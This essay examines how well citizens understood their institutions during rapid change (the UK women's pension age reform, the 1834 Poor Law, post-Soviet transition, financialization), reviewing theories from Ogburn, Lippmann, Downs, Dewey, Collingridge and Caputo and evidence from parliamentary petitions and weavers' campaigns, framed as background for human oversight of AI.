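# How well citizens understood their institutions during rapid historical change, and what this implies for overseeing AI

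## Three rapid transitions and what it means to understand an institution

An institution, in the broad sense, is a set of rules and the people who apply them, such as a pension system, a court, a parish that pays poor relief, or a stock exchange. Most people deal with many institutions and understand few of them well. They get by because the rules usually change slowly enough for them to learn the parts that matter from experience, neighbors and newspapers. When the rules change quickly, people can fall behind, and may not know how an institution reaches its decisions, who makes them, or how to challenge them.

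The problem has become practical again as governments and companies hand decisions to artificial intelligence. Human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop an automated decision system, requires someone who understands the system well enough to check it. Historians, economists and political scientists have evidence on how well people understood their institutions during three earlier upheavals: British industrialization, the end of communist rule in Russia and eastern Europe, and the growth of finance before the crash of 2008. Theorists have also named parts of the problem. For example, William Ogburn used "cultural lag" for the delay between a material change and the adjustment of customs and institutions, and Nicholas Caputo uses "scrutability" for how easily outsiders can understand government action and who is responsible for it.

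### What there is to know about a pension

In 1995 the British Parliament raised the age at which women could draw the state pension from 60 to 65, phasing in the increase by date of birth between 2010 and 2020. A second Act, in 2011, sped up the timetable and raised the age to 66, so some women had to wait six years longer than they had once expected.

Practical understanding means knowing how to get what one needs from an institution, without necessarily knowing how it works. A woman born in 1954 would have it if she knew her pension age and how to claim the money. Understanding of mechanism means knowing how an institution's rules produce its outcomes. She would have this if she knew that a schedule in the 1995 Act tied her pension age to her birthday and that the 2011 Act then moved the dates. Understanding of responsibility means knowing which person or body made a decision and can change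 it. She would have this if she knew that Parliament had set the age while the Department for Work and Pensions had taken on the job of publicizing it, so that complaints about the age and complaints about the publicity belonged in different places.

People can know that an institution has changed without knowing how the change affects them. *Women's State Pension age* (2021), a report by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against British government departments, collected the pensions department's own survey results. In 2003–04, 62% of working-age women knew that the pension age was going to rise, but only 43% of the women affected knew that their own was 65, or somewhere between 60 and 65. By 2006, 90% of women aged 45 to 54 knew about the rise. Yet in another survey that year, half of the women whose pension age lay between 60 and 65 still thought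 it was 60. Many of them must have heard about the reform and gone on planning for the wrong date.

The Ombudsman and ministers have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. The Ombudsman stressed the 43% and found maladministration because the department should have started writing to women individually 28 months before it did. Ministers stressed the 90% and argued in *Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026) that women who knew the age was rising could have looked up their own. They also pointed out, fairly, that the 43% covered affected women aged 16 and over, many of them decades from retirement. Both readings are consistent with the figures, but they differ over which kind of knowledge counts. None of the figures shows whether women knew whom to hold responsible.

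Contestation means challenging a decision or rule through petition, vote, court, strike, protest or formal comment, and the pension case has involved a lot of it. Campaigners lost in the High Court in 2019 and the Court of Appeal in 2020, because the law had never obliged the department to notify anyone. Complaints to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman went better, but an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. The Ombudsman doubted that the department would provide one, so it asked Parliament to intervene. The government refused compensation in December 2024. It agreed to decide again after a legal challenge brought up a 2007 research report whose findings officials had left out of their advice to ministers. In January 2026 it apologized for the delay and refused again. UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) shows that when an MP raised the matter that October, the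 department referred back to the January decision.

By then the campaigners knew very well who was responsible, but understanding the institution later did not win these women any money. Many had learned who was responsible because their practical understanding had been inadequate years earlier. Vigorous protest is therefore poor evidence that people understood an institution while it was changing.

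### Understanding at second hand

Very few people check their pension age against an Act of Parliament. Most rely on an intermediary, such as a union, newspaper, inspector, lawyer, party or expert group, to understand an institution on their behalf. The government's 1993 plan assumed that many employers would write to their staff about the new pension age, and the UK Government now lists trade unions and the charity Citizens Advice among the places where women could have learned about it.

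Political scientists have tested how far such help can substitute for knowledge. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed California voters who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which side the insurance industry was on voted much as well-informed voters did. So an individual's ignorance does not by itself show a loss of control. A mill hand who cannot work out a piece-rate formula may still be well protected if the union's secretary can work it out.

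The arrangement has weak points, though. The intermediary has to understand the institution, have some reason to report on it honestly, and reach the people who need the report. After a rapid change there may be nobody with long experience of the new body, and the old experts may have lost their posts along with the old one. Reaching people is hard even in calm conditions. When the pensions department mailed out millions of automatic pension forecasts between 2004 and 2006, 46% of people with a good knowledge of pensions read the mailing, against 16% of those with little or none. (The forecasts, as the Ombudsman noted, did not mention that the pension age was changing.)

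### Britain, about 1780 to 1850

The move from farm labor to industrial work in England and Wales largely happened before these decades, not during them as is often assumed. *When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) puts 43% of the male labor force in manufacturing, construction and utilities as early as 1701, and that share hardly changed over the next two centuries. From the later eighteenth century, machines and factories replaced hand tools, and industry gathered on the coalfields of the Midlands and the north-west while much of the south and east lost it. Manchester had fewer than 10,000 people in 1700 and did not legally count as a town. *The first urban society* (Davenport, 2024) reports that by 1851 more than half of the British population lived in towns or cities, which was true of no other country at the time.

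"Rapid" fairly describes what happened to particular towns, trades and public bodies, but not the growth of national output per head. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate at which income takes about 145 years to double. Growth per head in the first half of the nineteenth century was a little slower than in the half-century after the Black Death.

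Poor relief was among the public institutions that changed abruptly. Until 1834 some 15,000 parishes ran it, and a man out of work took his case to parish officers he probably knew. The Poor Law Amendment Act of that year replaced this system with about 600 elected boards of guardians, each with a workhouse and covering some 25 parishes on average, according to UK Parliament's *Poor Law reform*. Ratepayers elected the guardians and had up to six votes each, depending on the value of their property, according to Higginbotham's *The 1834 Poor Law Amendment Act*. Inspectors from a new Poor Law Commission in London supervised the boards, and the able-bodied were to get no more help outside the workhouse. Neither ministers nor Parliament directly controlled the Commission, according to The Victorian Web. So a pauper in 1835 might learn within a week that he had to go to the workhouse or get nothing,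 and still have no idea who had made that rule.

Parliamentary elections excluded most people too, so for most people contestation meant something other than voting. *The 1832 Reform Act* (Salmon, 2025) estimates that the Act raised the electorate from around 11% to 18% of adult men. The Act still left out most of the working class and for the first time formally restricted the vote to "male persons". Across the boroughs, at least one existing voter lost the vote for every three people who gained it, and in the Essex borough of Maldon the number of electors fell from over 3,000 to 716. *How many people could vote in the UK* (Spychal, 2026) calculates that at most 16.6% of adult men were registered at the 1847 election, or about 4% of all inhabitants. The share of men registered ranged from one in fifty in County Mayo to more than half in the Yorkshire borough of Beverley.

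### Russia and eastern Europe after 1989–1991

The transition from communism was clearly rapid. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in the second half of 1989, and Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and on 2 January 1992 Russia freed most of its prices, which rose about 26-fold over the year. That October the Russian government began voucher privatization, giving citizens certificates they could exchange for shares in state enterprises. The vouchers had expired by mid-1994. Russian output shrank by roughly 40% between the start of the 1990s and 1998.

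Soviet citizens knew which shops had deliveries on which days, how to get an apartment through a workplace and whose favor was worth having. Much of this was purely practical understanding, as they had little chance of finding out how planners set the targets, and a good part of it lost its value in a few months. Intermediaries were poorly placed to help, because official trade unions and newspapers had served the party and the new political parties were often only months old.

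Adults could already vote under communism, but the elections offered no real choice. Competitive elections came with the transition or just before it. Poland held partly free elections in June 1989, Hungary and Czechoslovakia held free ones in 1990, and Russia held a contested presidential election in June 1991, which Boris Yeltsin won. Russians could choose a president before the economic reforms began, but they had much less say over the reforms themselves. Yeltsin introduced large parts of them by decree, and in the autumn of 1993 he used the army against a parliament that opposed the reforms.

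### Finance from the 1970s to 2008

Financialization is the growing role of financial markets, products and motives in the economy, households and government. It has no single starting date. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price, which led to floating exchange rates and a large new business in trading currencies and insuring against changes in their value. American brokers lost their fixed commissions in 1975. A 1978 tax law made possible the 401(k), a retirement account whose value depends on the worker's investments, and over the following decades these accounts replaced many pensions that employers had guaranteed. Congress began phasing out ceilings on deposit interest in 1980, and London opened its stock exchange to outside firms in the "Big Bang" of October 1986. A 1999 American law let commercial and investment banks combine, and another in 2000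 left most privately negotiated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price or event) largely unregulated.

For most of this period, households encountered the change one product at a time, through a credit card, a mortgage or a choice of funds. American household debt rose from about two-thirds of disposable income in the mid-1970s to about 130% in 2007. The face value of privately negotiated derivatives worldwide grew faster, from about $72 trillion in 1998 to over $670 trillion by mid-2008, a few months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

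Practically every adult citizen in Britain and most in the United States could vote throughout. But bank capital and derivatives rarely decided elections, and many of the important rules came from regulators, central banks and the Basel Committee, an unelected body of central bankers and bank supervisors founded in 1974. A voter could know who ran the government without knowing who had decided how much capital a bank must hold.

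### Four tests for the evidence

The evidence on these periods ranges from petitions to controlled experiments, and much of it comes from people who were trying to prove something other than how well citizens understood their institutions. Four questions help in judging how much weight to give each piece.

1. Is there a baseline from before the change? Without one, a low score afterwards may be nothing more than the normal level of public knowledge. The pension case fails here. The earliest survey the Ombudsman could trace dates from 2000–01, five years after the Act. Women's pension age had been 60 since 1940, so most women in 1990 could probably have named it, but that is a guess.

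2. Did anyone measure understanding, or do scholars infer it from behavior? A riot, a petition and a quiet town all invite inference, and a quiet town may be content, ignorant or afraid. Asking people directly is better, but they tend to overrate themselves. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, found that people thought they understood policies less well once they had tried to explain in detail how the policies work. The experimenters also reported that explaining made opinions more moderate, an effect that did not reappear in the preregistered replications in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. For judging surveys it is the overconfidence that matters. "What is your pension age?" is a better question than "Did you know it was going up?", and both are better than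 "How well do you understand pensions?"

3. Does the evidence connect understanding with contestation? People may understand a decision and have no means of fighting it, or fight it successfully with a wrong idea of how it works. A study that measures knowledge alone leaves open whether more of it would have changed anything, and a count of protests leaves open what the protesters knew.

4. Can speed be separated from complexity, hardship and lack of political power? The economic historian Karl Polanyi blamed the social damage of industrialization on the pace of economic change relative to the pace at which society could adapt, an argument that Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* likens to a mathematical model of two rates. The trouble is that fast changes are often also complicated, painful and imposed on people without much power. The pension reform is a useful warning, since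 Parliament gave fifteen years' notice before the first woman had to wait longer, and half of one affected group still had the wrong age in mind eleven years in. Confusion on that scale evidently does not require speed. Comparing the three transitions helps a little, because most Britons of the 1830s had no vote, Russians of the 1990s had votes and collapsing incomes, and Americans before 2007 had votes and, for the most part, a growing economy. If people lost track of their institutions in all three, neither disenfranchisement nor economic collapse can be a necessary condition for it. How much of the rest to put down to speed is something that three cases cannot settle.

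## Theories of why citizens lose track of institutions

Some theorists think people lose track of institutions because the institutions change too fast. Others think most people would not follow them however slowly they changed. Still others think governments become harder to follow as they get better at their work. The oldest of these theories predate opinion polling and rest mostly on examples, but all the theories can be tested against records or surveys.

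### Customs that outlast the conditions they suited

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the theory of cultural lag in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He separated material culture, such as tools, factories and houses, from non-material culture, such as laws, beliefs and customs. He used the term adaptive culture for the laws and customs that fit people's lives to their material conditions. When a new machine arrives, the old rules may no longer suit it. Harm then builds up during the lag, which lasts until somebody devises better rules and persuades society to accept them.

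One of Ogburn's examples is compensation for industrial accidents. Powered machinery made serious injuries common, but an injured American worker still had to sue the employer and prove negligence. Germany had a compensation plan in 1884, while American states began passing lasting compensation laws only around 1911, so a lack of ideas cannot explain the delay. Ogburn blamed it partly on the fact that workers felt the need for a new law but society as a whole had to pass it, and most people never went near a dangerous machine. His other causes include state legislatures that met only every two years. Customs can also change slowly because they depend on one another. Women's position depended on both industry and family life, so it changed slowly when industry changed and the family did not.

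Lags can end. *Social Change*, Floyd Allport's 1924 review of the book of the same name, describes how the move from farming to industry upset family life until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labor laws caught up.

Ogburn wrote mainly about laws and customs, but people also have to adapt by learning how to deal with a court or a pension office. Suppose they need five years to get used to a new set of rules. They are up to date half the time if the rules change every ten years, but always two or three changes behind if the rules change every two years. The theory predicts that understanding drops after a change and recovers if the new rules stay the same. It also predicts that people who learned the old rules take longer to adjust than people who never knew them. The British women who kept planning for a pension at 60 fit this second prediction.

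Ogburn usually described machines changing first and rules later, which fits industrial Britain better than Russia in 1992, where the factories stayed the same and the law about who owned them changed. He allowed for such cases. It is harder to decide whether a lag exists at all. Ogburn's examples include the Hopi of Arizona, who still lived on top of steep mesas, and carried their water up several hundred feet, fifty years after the raids that he thought had driven them there. He counted this as a probable lag but admitted that nobody was sure why they lived on top in the first place. If they had other reasons to stay, there was no lag.

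Critics have made this point for a century. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, calls the hypothesis unsound, partly because Ogburn selected his cases and assumed that the parts of a culture ought to fit together. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the hypothesis stayed popular because talk of lags let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides. The objection is weaker when applied to lags in factual knowledge. Whether a custom is out of date is a matter of opinion, but a survey can compare what people believe about their pension age with the law.

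### Too many public affairs and too little time

In "The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads", the first chapter of *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) used a story to show how people act on a picture of the world that may be out of date. A few English, French and German people lived on an island that had no telegraph cable. They went on being friends for over six weeks after their countries went to war, until a mail steamer arrived in September 1914 and its captain told them the news.

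Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, came to believe that more news would not cure most ignorance of public affairs. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that a citizen has a job, a family and a few spare hours, while public questions have no limit. He read one civics textbook that described problems for five hundred pages without advising readers which ones to attend to. While a citizen studies one question, the others change, and Lippmann said that even he could not keep up, though he followed public affairs for a living. He thought schools could not fill the gap, because children who learned the problems of 1925 would face different ones in 1935.

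He borrowed from Ogburn the idea that a problem arises when two connected things change at different rates. Cars troubled cities because factories produced them faster than cities could widen streets or train police, and faster than drivers learned to drive considerately. But he thought speed only worsened an existing problem, which was that a citizen with a few spare hours a week could not master the tariff, the railroads and the sewers even if none of them changed.

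According to Lippmann, the public can step in during a crisis and back one side. It has to judge by "coarse signs", such as whether the person who broke a rule had first sought the consent of those affected. Open debate is useful even to people who cannot follow the arguments, because rival advocates tend to expose one another's interests. The California voters in Lupia's survey who took their cue from the insurance industry were using such a sign.

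If he was right, few people should understand how an institution works before, during or after a rapid change. Protest should increase when daily life is interrupted and subside once a workable settlement appears, whether or not the settlement is just. His figures are a poor test of this. He pointed out that turnout in American presidential elections fell from about 81% in 1896 to 52% in 1920, and that barely half of Chicago's eligible voters took part in the 1923 election for mayor. But 1920 was the first presidential election in which women could vote nationwide, and southern states had kept Black citizens from voting for much of the period between 1896 and 1920. People can also understand an institution well and choose not to vote.

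Lippmann also noticed who read the accounts that railroads published. A few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' agents did, and everyone else had other things to do. Anthony Downs, an economist, turned that kind of observation into arithmetic in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), where he explained rational ignorance. Let p be the chance that one person's informed choice decides the outcome, B the benefit to that person of the better outcome, and c the cost of learning enough to choose. Learning pays only if

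p × B > c

Suppose that a better banking law would be worth $10,000 to a voter, that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter, and that understanding the law takes ten hours, which the voter values at $20 each. The voter's expected gain is a tenth of a cent, for $200 worth of time. When the same person chooses a mortgage, they make the decision alone, so if a careful choice saves $3,000, ten hours of study are well worth it. A bank that stands to lose $50 million from the law, and has a one in a hundred chance of getting it changed, has an expected gain of $500,000 from trying, which is a strong reason to hire lawyers.

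How fast the law changes hardly matters to the voter in this example. Even if the law stayed the same for twenty years and the voter spread the $200 over five elections, they would still spend $40 per election to gain a tenth of a cent. Speed can matter for private decisions, because knowledge that costs $200 and saves $50 a year is worth acquiring only if the rules last more than four years.

Downs's theory predicts that people will be ignorant of collective decisions in quiet periods as well as turbulent ones. Testing this requires a measure of what people knew before the reform. Downs would also expect people to know more about what they choose for themselves than about what voters choose together. Widespread mistakes about people's own mortgages would count against the theory, unless mortgages were so complicated that learning about them took a great deal of effort.

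One objection is that the same arithmetic gives people little reason to vote, yet millions do. Some vote out of duty or because they enjoy politics. Others care about their fellow citizens, which raises B. This objection weakens the prediction but doesn't overturn it. A voter who valued the law's benefit to each of 100 million other people at $5 would have a p × B of $50, enough to justify two hours of study but not ten.

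### Consequences that people cannot trace

The philosopher John Dewey agreed that no citizen could be competent in everything. He thought citizens lost track of institutions because industrial society had hidden its workings, and that people could do something about it (*The Public and Its Problems*, 1927).

His argument starts with a deal between two people. The deal is private if it affects only them. If it affects others, and they notice and want some control over it, those others form a public and can appoint officials to act for them. In the machine age, this sequence broke down because people could no longer notice the effects clearly enough. Indirect effects became so numerous, and came from so far away, that they were "felt rather than perceived", and people suffered them without being able to say where they came from.

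American farmers were one of his examples. During the First World War, demand for food drove up prices, politicians urged farmers to grow more, and many farmers took on mortgages. After the war, impoverished countries could no longer buy as much and prices collapsed, but the farmers still had mortgages to pay. They knew they were in trouble, but they could hardly have foreseen how foreign debts, currencies and wartime borrowing would combine to cause it, and they had about as much control over it as over the weather.

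Dewey put more weight on the speed of change than Lippmann did. He asked how a public could organize when it would not stay in one place. People moved to cities, industries rose and fell, and a question could change while voters were still trying to understand it. For example, the government had acquired a plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make nitrates during the First World War. While politicians argued over what to do with it, inventors found cheaper ways of making nitrates.

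Dewey's remedy was constant investigation of social conditions, published quickly and in writing people would want to read. Experts would investigate, and everyone else would judge what the findings meant for them. The wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, he wrote, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Dewey thought of knowledge as something a society builds up and shares, which reduces the effort each member needs to become informed. This is also the best answer to Downs, who wrote thirty years later and treated each voter as acquiring knowledge alone. For example, a mechanic in the 1920s could talk about amperes, as Isaac Newton could not, without being cleverer than Newton.

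If a town gained a good newspaper or a thorough public inquiry, Dewey would expect its residents to become better at tracing their troubles to the right source than people in similar towns without one. He would expect people in those other towns to describe their hardships accurately but often blame the wrong cause. Lippmann would expect the new information to help insiders but leave most people's understanding about the same.

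Dewey's position is difficult to refute. He said that the knowledge a democratic public needs did not yet exist, and he named conditions necessary for it without explaining how to meet them. When a public information campaign fails, a supporter can always reply that the inquiry was too slow or the writing too dull. To test his position fairly, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as adequate information.

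### Understanding that comes too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it and changing it has become slow and expensive. In the 1900s, a British royal commission on motor cars worried a good deal about the dust cars raised from untarred roads. Nobody could yet have said what cars would do to cities, and by the time people could, they lived and worked in places they needed a car to reach. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that leave room to correct mistakes cheaply, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

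The dilemma differs from public ignorance because experts face it as much as everyone else. It also applies to institutions. For example, a Russian who worked out what a privatization voucher could buy only after the vouchers had expired could no longer use one to get shares.

If this is a good account of institutional change, understanding and protest should often peak after a change has become hard to reverse, and late challengers should win compensation or amendments more often than a return to the old rules. Speed matters when commitments accumulate faster than people learn. Testing the account requires establishing, for each case, when people could have known what was happening and when it became hard to undo. Cases in which people understood early, objected and lost anyway would count against it, because those people would have lacked power rather than understanding.

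### Expert government and the American railroads

In August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and 29 passengers died. An investigation found that the railroad company had broken no existing law. American railroads grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890. Their prices caused even more trouble than their accidents. They charged some customers more than others, and neither courts nor state legislatures could work out what rate was reasonable. A rate set inside Illinois could ruin farmers in Iowa who shipped grain to Chicago, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate traffic beyond their borders.

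Congress responded in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose five members served fixed terms and could examine the railroads' books. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, treats it as the first modern American response to what he calls the capability-accountability trap. The trap works like this:

1. A new technology creates problems that ordinary government cannot handle.
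2. The government hires experts and gives them power to act.
3. Judges, legislators and voters cannot follow the experts' work, so they cannot tell whether it serves the public.
4. To regain some control, they require hearings, written reasons and published records.
5. These procedures accumulate until people need expert help to follow them too.

The Commission went through the early steps in about 25 years. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given it power to set future rates, so it could do little more than collect data. Congress granted the power expressly in 1906 and extended it in 1910. After that, a shipper who thought the commissioners had misread the market had few ways to challenge them. Judges could not assess the economics, legislators met too seldom to intervene, and voters could not remove a commissioner. The courts settled on checking whether the Commission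 had held a proper hearing and had enough evidence on record, which did not tell the shipper whether the rate was right.

Caputo sees the same pattern in the New Deal, which led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and in the environmental regulation of the 1970s, which relied on computer models that few judges could evaluate. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said in 1984, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The procedures have themselves become a burden. A recent change to a single number in the American air quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble, although the law calls for a "concise" statement. Caputo calls the delay, expense and distance from the public a "scrutability tax".

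His term scrutability covers two things. Outsiders may be able to understand the evidence, assumptions and tradeoffs behind a particular decision, which is close to understanding of mechanism, or they may be able to identify who made it, which is understanding of responsibility. A reform can improve one without the other. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the protection that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of expert agencies at will. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make responsibility easier to see, since voters can now blame the president. It does nothing to explain why an agency chose one number over another, and he expects the loss of independent expertise to make government less capable. (He would rather use AI to make complicated decisions cheaper to understand.)

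Scrutability is roughly the reverse of legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for how easily a state can read the society it governs. Scott described how governments imposed permanent surnames, land registers and standard measures, which let officials tax and conscript people they had never met. The Commission similarly made the railroads keep uniform accounts, a requirement the Supreme Court upheld in 1912. The accounts made the railroads more legible to the Commission, but they did not show a farmer how the Commission used that information when it set the price of moving his grain.

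If the trap is real, later reforms that add procedures should lengthen the records behind each decision, while effective participation narrows to organizations that can pay for lawyers and technical staff. If ordinary people used the new procedures in large numbers and got rules changed, that would count against the theory.

Caputo's evidence comes mostly from statutes, court cases and legal scholarship, so it shows much more about what judges and agencies struggled with than about what the public understood. He also focuses on technology, though he says politics mattered too. Farmers could not have calculated a fair freight rate, but they identified the railroads as the source of their trouble and, after decades of campaigning, got Congress to regulate them through the 1887 Act. They seem more like Dewey's wearer of the pinching shoe than a public that had lost track of who was responsible.

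### Prosperity without understanding

Perhaps people can do without much of this knowledge. Lippmann thought that most of the world's work goes on without direction from public opinion, as farmers decide what to plant and mechanics decide which job to take. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. More recently, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi have described AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies.

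Britain's slow but lasting growth gives this view some support, since surely nobody understood the economy as a whole. Citizens' lack of understanding is therefore not evidence that their institutions were failing.

But the manufacturer in Hayek's example can respond to the price by buying less tin or using another metal. A pauper in 1835 could not take his case to another board of guardians. To get more than the workhouse, he had to get a decision changed, and it helped to know who had made it. A buyer also can't tell from the price whether it rose because of bad luck or policy. In 1931 the main tin-producing countries agreed to restrict their output. A price rise caused by that agreement would have looked to a buyer like one caused by a flooded mine. The sensible response in the workshop was the same either way, but the buyer had someone to complain to only if the agreement was the cause.

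Lippmann partly addressed this difficulty. He wrote that the public leaves power alone when it causes no crisis, and that "Somebody must challenge arbitrary power first." The public can then come to that person's aid. He did not explain how the first challenger learns enough to act, or what happens when an institution is so new that nobody outside it understands it. The challenger is often an intermediary, or someone the institution has hurt badly enough to make the effort worthwhile. Petitions, court records and official inquiries, unlike growth figures, can sometimes show whether a society has enough such people, because they record what challengers asked for and whom they blamed.

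## Petitions, riots and official inquiries in industrial Britain

Nobody surveyed British workers in 1780 or 1840 about how Parliament or the poor law worked, so historians have to rely on what workers wrote, what they attacked and what they told official inquiries. A well-argued petition is good evidence that its writers understood an institution, but it is much weaker evidence about the people who signed it and no evidence about those who did not.

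### A million petitions

Any British subject could petition the House of Commons, including women, people who could not write and people in the colonies. Huzzey and Miller, in *Public Petitions to the House of Commons, 1780-1918*, describe a dataset of more than a million of these petitions. They counted only "public" petitions, which asked for measures that would apply generally, and left out requests for a particular canal or road. From 1833 a parliamentary committee listed every public petition by subject and counted the signatures, so the two historians copied its yearly summaries. For earlier years they went through the Commons' daily journals and judged for themselves which petitions were public. They found about 47,000 petitions from 1780 to 1832 and 953,926 from 1833 to 1918. The later ones carried almost 165 million signatures. (Clerks seldom recorded signatures before 1833.)

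Petitioning grew much faster than the population. Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, report that the Commons received 144 public petitions in 1801 and 18,056 in 1841, while the population of England, Wales and Scotland rose by 76%. Far more people petitioned than voted. General elections could be seven years apart, but people could sign a petition at any time. Petitioning also surged after the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867 had given more men the vote, so people did not treat it simply as a substitute for voting. The totals cannot show how many different people signed, because some signed several petitions a year and the original sheets with their names have not survived.

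From 1833 to 1918, about 36% of petitions dealt with religious questions and 29% with social ones, such as drink and schooling, while only 3% dealt with the economy. Legal, economic and infrastructure questions made up two-fifths of the subjects raised but only about a tenth of the petitions, because they mainly attracted experts and people with a direct interest. Lippmann noticed much the same pattern among readers of railroad accounts. Religion could also be the reason for petitions about factories. The Commons' busiest session was in 1843, when it received 33,764 petitions, many of them against a factory bill. The objectors were mostly Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared that the bill would put the Church in charge of factory children's schools.

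The petitions are more useful for showing whom people held responsible. Apart from two campaigns, in 1837–38 and 1878–79, relatively few opponents of the 1834 Poor Law petitioned the Commons about it. Huzzey and Miller explain that opponents, like paupers, petitioned the Poor Law Commission and the local boards of guardians instead. In the 1860s people in Bolton correctly took their quarrels over a recreation ground's opening hours to the town council. So at least some people worked out fairly soon which of the new bodies could help them, though anyone who never found out where to write would be missing from the records.

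The people who wrote a petition and those who signed it could differ greatly in what they knew. Campaign headquarters sent out printed texts with blank sheets for signatures, much as campaigners later supplied form letters about the Volcker Rule, an American restriction on banks' trading. Some campaigns paid canvassers, and in 1869 a group campaigning for Sunday observance took one of its own canvassers to court for forging names. But organizers often collected signatures at public meetings, where people could hear the arguments first. Miller (2024), in *A Nation of Petitioners*, argues that such meetings, along with recruitment and publicity, explain why people kept petitioning although most petitions failed.

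The largest petitions came from the Chartists, a working-class movement for democratic reform. According to UK Parliament, they demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot, annual elections, constituencies of equal size, pay for MPs and an end to MPs' property qualification. Their first petition, in 1839, was almost three miles long and had 1,280,000 signatures. UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition* reports that women made up as much as a quarter of the signers in places that counted them separately. The Commons voted 235 to 46 against considering the petition. The Chartists' 1842 petition had 3.3 million signatures, around three times the number of registered voters. History of Parliament's *The 1842 Chartist petition* (2018) reports that MPs voted 287 to 49 against letting the petitioners put their case in person.

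The Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor claimed that the third petition, in 1848, had 5.75 million signatures. UK Parliament's *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions* reports that the Commons' committee took three days to count them and found just under 2 million. Some were obvious fakes, such as Queen Victoria's. But false names did not always mean fraud. Huzzey and Miller cite the historian Paul Pickering's suggestion that workers may have used them to avoid punishment by employers and landlords. The Commons rejected this petition too.

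The Chartists who drafted these texts understood how the electoral system produced its results. In 1842 they pointed out that Guildford, with 3,920 inhabitants, had two MPs, the same number as Tower Hamlets, with 300,000. Nobody knows how many of the 3.3 million signers could have explained this, although the six demands were short and most signers could probably have named a few. MPs rejected the petition in 1842, but not because it was hard to follow. Five of the six demands had become law, at least roughly, by 1918.

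### Weavers who knew the law

Textile workers knew a good deal about legislation well before the Chartists. Parliament had regulated the woolen trade since the Middle Ages. A 1552 statute banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of the cloth before workers sheared it smooth, and a 1563 statute required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades. Employers had stopped obeying much of this by 1800, but it was still the law, and workers began to insist that employers follow it. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, Parliament responded in 1803 by temporarily stopping prosecutions under the old laws while it considered what to do about them.

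On 13 February 1806, according to Hansard, an admiral presented a petition from weavers in Gloucestershire. The weavers said that their employers, the master clothiers, had tried to get nearly all the old laws repealed, failed, and settled for suspending them. The weavers had not opposed the suspension because they understood that the clothiers would bring in a bill to revise the laws early in the next session. No such bill appeared. Each year, according to the petition, the clothiers waited until the session was nearly over, pleaded that there was no time for an inquiry, and got another suspension.

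The weavers knew which laws protected them, who was breaking them and how the clothiers were using the parliamentary calendar. The Commons ordered the petition to "lie upon the table", which committed the House to nothing, but it did appoint a committee on the trade that year. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) began by stating that the industry was not in decline. In 1809 Parliament repealed the old woollen laws for good.

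The weak point in the workers' case was that it depended on courts and MPs agreeing that laws from the 1550s applied to machines of the 1800s. The shearing frame cut the surface of the cloth and threatened the hand shearers' jobs. *The Industrial Revolution* calls it "undoubtedly a new invention". A worker could know the wording of the statute and still be wrong about how a judge would apply it.

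Workers also failed to get the apprenticeship law enforced. After they petitioned, a committee took evidence, and they persuaded its chairman, who had at first favored abolishing compulsory apprenticeship. Parliament still repealed the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. In the Hansard report of the debate of 27 April that year, an MP who favored repeal called the law's supposed protection a "curse" and said that apprenticeships were just as common in trades it did not cover.

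These cases count against any theory that explains workers' defeats mainly by confusion. Collingridge's dilemma, for instance, concerns people who find out about a problem too late, but the weavers objected while the laws were still in force. They lost because their employers had more influence and most MPs had come to favor free markets. The weavers' jobs depended on the cloth statutes, so they had strong reasons to learn them. That they knew more about these laws than most Britons did is consistent with Downs's argument.

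### The framework knitters and Ned Ludd

Framework knitters made stockings in the villages around Nottingham, usually on frames they rented by the week. Merchants called hosiers gave them work and paid by the piece. Around 1810, demand and piece rates fell. Some hosiers also sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn up at the back, which workers with little training could make on wide frames. Traditional stockings were knitted in one shaped piece. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, writes that the knitters thought cut-ups illegal under their trade company's charter from Charles II, which also allowed the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods.

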